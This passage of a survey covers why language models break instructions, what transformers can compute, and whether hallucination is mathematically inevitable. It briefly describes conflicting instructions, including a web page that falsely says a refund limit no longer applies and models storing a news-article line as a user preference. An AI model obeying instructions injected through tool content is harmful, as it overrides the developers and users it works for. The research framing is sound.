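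Compliance did decline in a longer test with 40 conversations. By turn 50, GPT-5.4 passed 82.5% of checks and Gemini 32.5%. Inserting the active rule before every turn recovered about 62% of the lost compliance on average, but this is risky if the rule can change. In another experiment, the software kept inserting the old version of a rule after the user had revised or cancelled it. The models followed the old version in 26 of 35 cases, compared with one of 35 when they were given only the conversation.

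Agents that run for weeks have more time to drift from their instructions. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents recurring jobs in a simulation that replayed real news and market data. One agent, based on Claude Haiku, had to deliver a digest every day. It worked normally for a week, was idle for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. The software discarded old history when the context became too long but always kept the original instruction, so the agent still had access to it.

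This was a single run, and the researchers did not ask the agent to restate its instruction. Scheduling also affected the results. Agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite delivered every digest correctly when it used scheduled jobs. At least some of these failures therefore come from product design, and companies can fix them without changing the model.

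### Instructions that conflict

Models sometimes have to break one instruction to follow another. Suppose a shop's developer message forbids refunds above $100, a customer asks for a $300 refund, and a web page that the model opens says the limit no longer applies. Under OpenAI's ranking, the developer's message takes priority over the customer's, and the web page has no authority.

Models learn this ranking from examples. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to apply it. They trained the model to follow all its instructions when they were compatible, and to answer as if it had never seen any lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked one.

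Tests in 2025 found that such rankings were often unreliable. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues put simple conflicting requirements in the system and user messages of six models. The models often favoured a certain kind of requirement regardless of which message contained it. In another test, *IHEval*, the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly.

Text from tools was still a problem in 2026. For example, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a line from a news article as the user's preference, which the ranking should have prevented.

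An instruction can also conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Many models write a good recipe but break the rule. Models that the researchers had rewarded for obeying checkable rules tended to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a general test of reply quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A model that drops a requirement may therefore have learned to prioritize the main task.

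Training is the main explanation for these failures, because it is where models learn which instructions take priority. The architecture makes that priority harder to guarantee, since nothing in the network separates a developer's instructions from the text of a stranger's web page.

### Signs of failure before the reply

A model's activations can sometimes show, before it writes anything, that it is about to break an instruction. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of small open models as they read a prompt, and found a direction that predicted whether the reply would comply. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models comply more often without making their replies worse.

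The signal worked for new tasks but not for new kinds of instruction, so a developer could not use it as a general warning of failure. It was also more closely related to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task. This suggests that some models fail on instructions they can follow, and that rephrasing the request could sometimes fix the problem.

A model can use a reasoning trace to restate the rules and check a draft, but *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that asking models to reason first often made them worse at following simple, checkable instructions. Reasoning helped with some formatting rules, but in other cases the models neglected a simple requirement or broke it by adding material. An analysis of attention found that the models often gave less weight to the words of the instruction when they reasoned.

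Models trained to reason have generally done better. They had the highest scores on IFScale in 2025, and Guo and colleagues found that brief reasoning reduced outdated answers. But when Arize asked for a report with more than 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

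## What the transformer architecture can and cannot compute

A transformer uses the same number of layers in every pass, so its design fixes how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass. Within each layer, the model does many computations in parallel. A single pass should therefore struggle with problems in which every step needs the result of the previous one, and complexity theorists have largely confirmed this. Their results apply much less to a model that writes a reasoning trace or runs programs.

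### Circuits of fixed depth

The theory compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve when their depth stays the same for all input lengths and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if there are at least $k$.

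TC⁰ is a small class, but it includes useful problems such as multiplying two long numbers, sorting a list and deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs build a small circuit for each operation in a layer. The hardest operation is the attention average, which sums one number per token, but threshold gates can do this in constant depth. Because the number of layers is also constant, joining the circuits for all the layers keeps the total depth constant.

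The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which is enough to give every position its own number. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so for very long inputs the assumption allows more precision than they have. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the bound even for precision far beyond what is practical.

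The result concerns exact solutions on inputs that grow without limit, so it does not rule out a transformer solving short instances of a problem outside TC⁰, or finding approximate solutions to longer ones. It also does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed this question as open in August 2026. Researchers who say that a transformer "cannot" solve such a problem in one pass are relying on a conjecture that nearly all of them believe.

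### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, labeled ABCDE. Swapping the first and third gives CBADE. Swapping the third and fifth then gives CBEDA, and swapping the second and fourth gives CDEBA. The problem is to read a list of such swaps, of any length, and say where each cup ends up.

A light switch is easier to track. To know whether the light is on after a thousand instructions, one only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Counting doesn't work for the cups because the order of the swaps matters. Making the first two swaps in reverse order gives EBADC instead of CBEDA.

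Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use this problem to represent many others, such as following a chess game from a list of moves or tracking who holds which coin in a story. With five cups, it is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If a fixed-depth circuit with counting gates could solve it for every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which researchers consider very unlikely. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements break down into a few stages of counting, so the problem is in TC⁰.

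A solver can combine swaps in parallel instead of applying them one at a time. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while combining swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements and found that they learned methods close to this one.

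So the depth has to grow, but only slowly, and large models may already be deep enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) works out the numbers for a related problem, which is whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for every network with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

points. That is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. Merely listing a million points would fill the context window of most current models. For a deep model, then, the TC⁰ theorem may not rule out any list of swaps or network that a user could actually enter.

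The formula implies only that suitable weights exist, though, and training may not find them. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers with a fixed number of layers to track five objects. The transformers did not learn the task, but a simple recurrent network with one layer did. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that leading models could find connections in small networks almost perfectly, but that transformers had more difficulty learning to do so in larger ones. In practice, what a model has learned to do in one pass probably limits it long before the number of layers does.

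### Writing the state down

If the model writes a reasoning trace for the cups, it writes CBADE after the first swap, CBEDA after the second, and so on. Each pass only has to find the latest row and the next swap, then produce one token of the new row. A few layers are enough for this whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. The model now runs the same layers thousands of times, and the trace carries the order of the cups from one swap to the next.

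Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write that a transformer's depth limits the number of dependent steps it can compute, and that a trace of $T$ tokens raises this limit to about $T$. They trained transformers on several tasks that seem to require dependent steps, including rearrangements of five objects. Models without a trace needed a large number of layers or failed, while models with a trace needed only a few layers to succeed.

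How much a trace adds depends on its length. The table shows the main results for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Length of trace | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | The five cups at any length, but nothing that takes a computer much more than $n^2$ steps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
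| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the result about P by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction of movement, and these tokens serve as the machine's memory. To read the tape, the transformer uses attention to add up the earlier movements, which gives the current position, and then to find the last symbol written there.

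The proof uses a slightly altered normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over some tokens and gives the rest none. Newer work is closer to real models. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can compute anything a computer can if their traces can be of unlimited length.

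These theorems also describe what a model can compute with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical. A long trace also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each swap right, it has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand swaps without an error.

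Taking a vote among many short answers is not a substitute for one long reasoning trace. Counting the votes adds only one more layer of threshold gates, so the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long trace can do as much as exponentially many short ones.

A trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the view that much of this text is useless and could be removed. That view is compatible with the theorems because they treat the trace as working memory, but for a long enough list of swaps, the trace must still keep some record of the cups.

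### Looking something up twice in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a different limit without relying on any conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the professions of $n$ possible mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another.

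A single attention layer has trouble with this because it has to collect everything at once. When the token for John gathers information from the list of professions, it does not yet contain the name of John's mother. What arrives from that list would have to cover every profession, just in case. Describing an arbitrary list of $n$ professions, each chosen from $n$ possibilities, takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. But each attention head passes on only a weighted sum of $d$ numbers and the total of the weights. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the layer must sometimes fail if

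$$H(d+1)\,p < n\log_2 n$$

GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, each producing 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is $96\times129\times16 = 198{,}144$ bits. The right side exceeds this once the lists have about 14,350 entries. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If $R$ is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers at least

$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n}$$

of the questions wrongly, averaged over all possible lists. With 30,000 entries, $n\log_2 n$ is about 446,000, so $R$ is about 248,000 and the error rate is at least 18%.

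A prompt with two lists of 14,350 short sentences would run to roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-3's context window held only 2,048, so it could never receive a prompt long enough for the bound to apply, even to a single layer. Modern context windows are long enough, but the theorem covers only one layer and modern models have dozens. With two layers, the first can copy the name of John's mother to the end of the question, and the second can look up her profession.

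Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not hold for models with more than one layer, although they suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) has since proved a related limit for models with any fixed number of layers, using longer chains of lookups. The proof treats each layer as one round of messages between the parts of the prompt.

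Peng and colleagues present difficulty with function composition, such as using one fact to look up another, as a possible root cause of hallucination. This is a poor explanation for most of the hallucinations people encounter. A wrong birthday or an invented reference usually involves a single fact that the model never learned properly.

### "Hallucination Stations" and the replies to it

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from the fixed amount of work in a pass. They argue that a model cannot carry out a task that needs more operations than the pass performs. They put that number at about $N^2 d$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens and vectors with $d$ entries, whatever the prompt asks for. Their copy of Llama 3.2 3B always used 109,243,372,873 operations on 17 tokens, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation. Their theorem states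 that a model given a task that takes $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, "will unavoidably hallucinate".

The observation about a single pass is correct, but the theorem doesn't follow from it. The proof relies on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more time than a given limit. It does not show that every task people solve with a cubic method is one of those problems.

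One of the paper's examples, multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices, illustrates the difficulty. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. But the prompt must contain both matrices, so its length $N$ is at least $2n^2$ tokens, and $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. By this estimate, a single pass has more than enough operations. Matrix multiplication is also in TC⁰.

Another example is listing every string of $k$ tokens, which takes exponentially many steps. The model would write this list one token at a time, with a new pass for each, so its total computation would grow with the length of the answer. No computer could finish the list for large $k$ either. If a model replied that the list was too long, it would not be hallucinating.

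Sikka and Sikka do not think that reasoning models escape these limits, mainly because each step is still the same limited operation. But a computer processor also performs only simple operations, and it can solve hard problems by performing many of them in sequence. The result that transformers with reasoning traces of polynomial length can solve every problem in P directly contradicts this argument. Their other reason, that real models have far too small a token budget for many tasks, is sound, but this is a limit on time and money that loosens as computation gets cheaper.

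They also argue that one agent cannot reliably check another agent's work, because checking can be as hard as solving. Their example is proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. But specialised programs rule out most routes without examining them, and have proved routes through tens of thousands of cities to be the shortest. An agent with access to such a program only has to describe the problem to it correctly. The paper concedes that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and mentions research on combining models with more rigorous methods.

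In December 2026, Anthropic published strong evidence that the limits on a single pass do not apply to whole systems. One of its internal Claude models had found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question. The problem is about bounded linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator keeps some part of the space within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. The model constructed an operator that keeps no such part within itself.

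*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the proof is five pages long. Writing it out took thousands of passes, not counting any earlier reasoning. Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt this version, which passed three different proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

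If the model is a transformer, the TC⁰ theorem applied to each of its passes but did not prevent the discovery. The case also counters the argument about checking, because the proof was extremely hard to find, but a simple program can check each line of a formal proof against the rules.

### The causes of some well-known failures

The number of layers does not cause most of the few famous failures that critics often cite as evidence that transformers are limited by design.

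| Failure | Main cause | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Tokens hide the letters | Spelling the word out in a trace or running code avoids it |
| Reversing a learned fact | Training on text in one direction | Probably remains for rare facts, unless the fact is in the prompt |
| Two-hop questions | The order of lookups within a pass | One pass can answer some, and a trace makes the rest much easier |
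| Long multiplication | Training fails to find a method that exists | A trace helps, and a calculator gives exact answers |
| Long puzzles | Length of the answer, and errors in long traces | A model that can run code can solve many of them with a short program |

DeepSeek-V3 had trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it received the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K, and could count the letters only if it had learned how each token is spelled. Limited depth does not explain the trouble, since TC⁰ circuits are good at counting. A model that took single characters as input would not have this problem, but its inputs would be several times longer and so take more computation to process.

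The reversal curse is a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one in its training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, but only 33% of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity child. It could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify her son. Next-token training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, and web pages usually name the celebrity first. Models can generally use a fact in both directions when it is in the prompt, so attention itself is not the obstacle.

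A two-hop question requires two facts, one after the other. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could do both steps in one forward pass. When it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

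Other models do worse at combining facts they learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in different documents. The models could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they answered directly. This is probably because the model has to retrieve the first fact before it reaches the layers that store the second. If the second fact is stored in earlier layers, the pass cannot return to them. Writing down the intermediate answer starts a new pass from the first layer.

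In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested models on tasks with many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Peng and colleagues connect these results to complexity theory, since a transformer almost certainly cannot evaluate an arbitrary circuit in a single pass. But multiplication is a much easier problem and lies in TC⁰, so this argument does not explain GPT-4's errors.

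A later experiment suggests that the problem was training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, which has just 12 layers, to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training data. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out the steps. Ordinary training without the steps did not get beyond four digits.

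In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly hard versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, even though they had tokens left. Sikka and Sikka cite these results in support of their argument.

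Critics replied that the test also measured other things. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Writing out the fifteen-disk solution could exceed the models' output limit of about 64,000 tokens. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules with a boat that holds three. The test also didn't allow tools. In one reply, a model that could only write text wrote that a puzzle was impossible, then solved it when given tools.

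Even if a model's error rate per move stayed constant, its success rate on the Tower of Hanoi would appear to collapse as disks were added. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

The replies do not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution takes only eleven. Output limits cannot account for such an early error. The tower is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the model had probably seen it far more often in training.

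### How much fits in the weights

A model can hold only so many facts, whatever its design. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they could reproduce. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, and about half that with a hundred appearances. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters hold

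$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{8} = 2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{bytes} = 250\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Olmo 3's pretraining text has up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 24 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. That is nearly a hundred times what a model with a trillion parameters could store. Text is repetitive and can be compressed, but not by that much, so even a model that large would have to lose most of the detail.

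Still, 250 gigabytes is a lot of space for facts. A birthday takes $\log_2 365\approx 8.5$ bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people would take about 8.5 gigabytes, or 34 billion parameters, plus more space to record whose birthday each one is. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. It very probably had room for the computer scientist's birthday but didn't learn it because the date appeared too rarely in its training data, if at all.

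A database is also finite, but adding entries is easy, and a query can show that an entry is missing. Search tools therefore help with this limit in a way that longer traces do not.

### Recurrent, state-space and diffusion models

Another architecture might avoid any limits that come from the fixed number of layers. Recurrent networks process text one token at a time and update a state, a list of numbers that represents everything read so far. Each token adds a step that depends on the previous one, so a single recurrent layer can track the five cups in one pass. However, recurrent networks cannot process all the tokens of a document at once during training. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. *M²RNN* (2026) is an attempt to make this kind of recurrence practical for large language models.

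State-space models such as Mamba also carry a state forward, but they update it with a simpler rule so that training can run in parallel:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, $x_i$ is the input, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Merrill and colleagues proved that common versions are no better than transformers at the five-cups problem. In these versions, $A_i$ is either the same for every token or diagonal. A diagonal matrix can scale each entry of the state but can't move it to another position. In both cases, a TC⁰ circuit can calculate the effect of the whole sequence at once.

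Tracking the cups this way requires a matrix that rearranges entries and depends on the next swap. When Merrill and colleagues allowed such matrices, a one-layer model learned the task. Small details of the update rule can therefore matter more than whether people call a model recurrent.

Designs that carry a state have their own weakness because the state has a fixed size. A transformer can go back to any earlier token in its context window, but the computation required grows with the length of the text. A recurrent or state-space model has to select what to keep before the user's question arrives. It avoids the dilution of softmax attention, but it can lose an instruction completely. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) also shows that a one-layer state-space model is subject to a bound on function composition like the one for a single attention layer.

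Many recent models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, combine the two approaches. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that predicting the next token of a program can require both tracking a state and recalling an earlier line, so each kind of layer could make up for the other's weakness.

Diffusion language models start with a text in which all or most of the tokens are masked and fill it in over several rounds, revising many positions in each round rather than writing from left to right. Each round is a pass of fixed depth, so with a fixed number of rounds the model has the same kind of limit as a transformer without a reasoning trace. If the number of rounds grows with the length of the problem, the extra rounds can do much of what a trace does.

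Diffusion models are less prone to the reversal curse because they learn to fill in gaps from the words on both sides. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked models for the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, and their diffusion model did better than GPT-4o.

| Design | Dependent steps in one pass over $n$ tokens | Access to earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Fixed by the number of layers | Every token in the context window |
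| Recurrent network | At least $n$ | A state of fixed size |
| State-space model such as Mamba | Fixed by the number of layers | A state of fixed size |
| Diffusion model | Layers multiplied by rounds | Every token in the context window |

Changing the architecture does not help with the limits that come from tokens, storage or missing facts. A recurrent or diffusion model that receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K has the same trouble with letters as DeepSeek-V3, and its storage is also limited because it has a finite number of parameters. Kalai and colleagues' bound on errors also applies to such a model if it learns to match the distribution of its training text.

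## Whether hallucination is mathematically inevitable

Some researchers argue that no architecture, training method or prompt could eliminate hallucination. Their best-known arguments come from the theory of computation, the theory of language learning, the economics of auctions and the arithmetic of how small errors accumulate. The mathematics is less disputed than the assumptions. The relevance of each argument depends on whether its assumptions describe the models people use, and whether "hallucination" in that argument means a falsehood presented as fact.

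### A function that defeats every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A language model is a computer program that returns an output for every input.
2. For any such program, there is a computable function that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.
3. Any output that differs from the function's output is a hallucination.
4. The real world contains functions of this kind.
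5. Therefore every language model hallucinates in the real world.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* defines a "formal world" that pairs every possible input with its only correct output, given by a function $f$. Developers may train a model on as many of these pairs as they like. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from $f$'s on at least one input.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models down the side of a table and all the inputs along the top, and fill in each model's answers. This is a small example with yes-or-no questions:

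| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, $f$ | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The list of models can be infinite, and every stage of a model's training can have its own row, so further training doesn't help.

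A stronger version makes the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of the first n models on the list, which requires more than two possible answers. Model A then fails on every question, model B from question 2 onwards and model C from question 3 onwards. The list may contain only one model, so the result applies to any model on its own.

The argument is weakest where it applies the formal result to real questions. Suppose question 1 asks whether Paris is the capital of France. Model A answers "yes", so the construction defines "no" as the correct answer. The proof shows that each model fails on some function, but that function is built from the model's own answers and need not reflect the facts people ask about.

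Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems that are too hard for current models, such as writing out all $2^n$ strings of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet. A model has not said anything false if it replies that the list would be too long, and the same is true of the similar example from Sikka and Sikka.

Their definition of hallucination is also much wider than the ordinary one. Each input has only one correct output, so a spelling mistake, an arithmetic error and "I don't know" can all count as hallucinations. In their discussion they relax the definition and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, which need not resemble ours.

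The proof applies to any program that returns an output for every input, so it can't explain why language models state more falsehoods than other software does. Xu and colleagues exempt models that use search engines, databases or calculators, because these tools supply information about $f$ beyond the training examples. But a model combined with a fixed database and a calculator is still a program, so the same construction yields a function that it gets wrong.

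### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it. They construct a single set of correct answers on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. They also prove that a suitable training method can still make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

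These results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose users send input $i$ with probability $(1/2)^i$. If a model fails on every input after the twentieth, it fails on infinitely many, but the probability that a user sends one of them is

$$\sum_{i=21}^{\infty}\left(\frac12\right)^i=\left(\frac12\right)^{20}\approx 0.000001$$

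A user would encounter a failure about once in a million questions.

The theorem holds only if the training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions users later ask, every training answer is acceptable, and there is enough data. If developers know enough about how long users' inputs tend to be, they can calculate the required amount of data in advance. Otherwise a sufficient amount still exists, but they can't know beforehand what it is.

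The proof uses a program that memorises its training data. It returns the stored answer if the question is in that data, and a blank reply if it isn't. With enough data, this covers almost every question that users are likely to ask.

The guarantee can require an enormous number of training examples, because they must cover nearly all the short strings users might send. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible strings of just ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no training method can avoid this kind of growth unless it exploits some regularity in language. They use the memoriser as a theoretical example, not a practical proposal, to argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data, the training method or the amount of computation required, not the diagonal argument.

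This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, although it doesn't show that real models can reach a low error rate with the data that exists. If the memoriser's training answers are all true, it never states a falsehood, because all its failures are blank replies. The probability calculation doesn't show this.

### Breadth against validity

Another argument concerns what a model can learn from true examples alone:

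1. A good model should be able to produce every valid statement, including those absent from its training data.
2. It learns only from examples of valid statements.
3. In most cases of interest, no program can learn from such examples to produce all the valid statements and nothing else.
4. Therefore a model that can produce every valid statement can also produce invalid ones.

In this theory, a "language" is a set of valid strings, such as all the true statements about some subject. The learner knows a list of possible languages but not which one is real. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any such list, even an infinite one, there is a method that eventually produces only new, valid strings. Their method works by producing an ever narrower range of strings, and they left open whether a learner could avoid this narrowing.

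A toy language shows why hallucination is hard to avoid. Suppose the strings are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the learner knows that either all of them are valid or exactly one is not. The training data eventually lists every valid number, in some order. If 7 has not appeared after a million examples, it may be invalid, or it may just not have come up yet.

If the only goal is to avoid errors, a learner can easily do so by producing only unseen numbers larger than $n$ after $n$ examples. If 7 is the invalid number, the learner makes no errors from the seventh example onwards. But it also never produces small unseen numbers, even valid ones.

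Now suppose some learner could eventually produce all the unseen valid numbers and no invalid ones. We show it the numbers in order, but hold back 7. If 7 never appears, it must be the invalid number, so the learner has to rule it out eventually. As soon as it does, we show it 7 and hold back the next number it hasn't seen. If we repeat this forever, every number eventually appears, so all of them are valid, yet the learner has wrongly ruled out a valid number infinitely many times. If at some stage the learner never rules out the missing number, we can withhold that number for good, and the learner will always be able to produce an invalid one.

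Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) extended this kind of result to randomly drawn training data in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They call a model consistent if the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen goes to zero as the data grows, and say it has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. They proved that for a large class of languages, no program that writes one token at a time can achieve both, even if it can call a code interpreter. Consistency alone is much easier to achieve, and the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

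These definitions cover everything a model can produce, however unlikely. Because softmax never rules out a token, an ordinary language model with unrestricted sampling can produce any string. It therefore has breadth and is inconsistent from the start, even if it would produce a falsehood only once in a trillion replies, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of hallucination. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, a 2026 follow-up, similarly concludes that models that must achieve breadth in a timely way can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it.

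Developers can also train models on more than valid statements. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth, for any list of languages, if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the toy language, it can treat every number as valid until it sees one labelled invalid. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples, but their proof again assumes unlimited data.

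The demand for full breadth is the least realistic premise. An assistant doesn't need to be able to state everyone's birthday. If it answers "I don't know" when it hasn't learned a date, it gives up some breadth to avoid errors, and most users would accept that.

### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit in how a model combines what it has learned:

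1. A model's parts, such as its attention heads, each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the answer, like bidders in an auction.
2. An ideal answer requires four properties of this auction.
3. When all the parts hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it, no auction can have all four.
4. Losing any of the four leads to hallucination or to a needlessly weak answer.

In this model, each part submits a bid, which could be a pattern of activation, and a rule such as softmax turns the bids into a reply. Each part values some replies more than others and receives a credit or a charge. The four properties are:

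- **Truthfulness:** each part does best by reporting exactly what it has learned, whatever the others report.
- **Information conservation:** the credits and charges add up to zero.
- **Participation:** a part with relevant knowledge never ends up worse off for taking part.
- **Optimality:** the reply is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The proof adapts a result from economics, the Green–Laffont theorem. If an auction is to be truthful and optimal, the theorem fixes each part's payment except for an amount that depends only on the other parts' reports. These adjustable amounts must cover a total credit that depends on what everyone reveals. With two parts, A and B, the payments can balance only if

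$$\text{credit(both)}+\text{credit(neither)}=\text{credit(only A)}+\text{credit(only B)}$$

Suppose, as a simple case, that the total credit equals the number of different facts revealed. If A and B hold different facts, the equation is $2+0=1+1$ and the payments can balance. If they hold the same fact, the equation becomes $1+0=1+1$, which is false. Karpowicz calls a shared fact like this "contested". With more than two parts, a fact is contested only if all of them hold it.

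The proof uses only truthfulness, optimality and balanced payments, and Karpowicz notes that it doesn't need participation. He also notes that the conflict disappears if honesty has to be the best policy only on average, rather than against every possible set of reports. It also disappears if a single available reply can express all the relevant truth, which is often possible for simple questions, such as when someone's birthday is.

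The auction is a questionable description of a transformer. Attention heads don't choose strategies, and training adjusts all of them together to reduce one loss. It isn't obvious why a truthful answer would require payments between them that add up to zero. The theorem's condition also seems almost the opposite of what happens in a typical hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 probably gave the wrong birthdays because no part of it had learned the right one, rather than because every part had.

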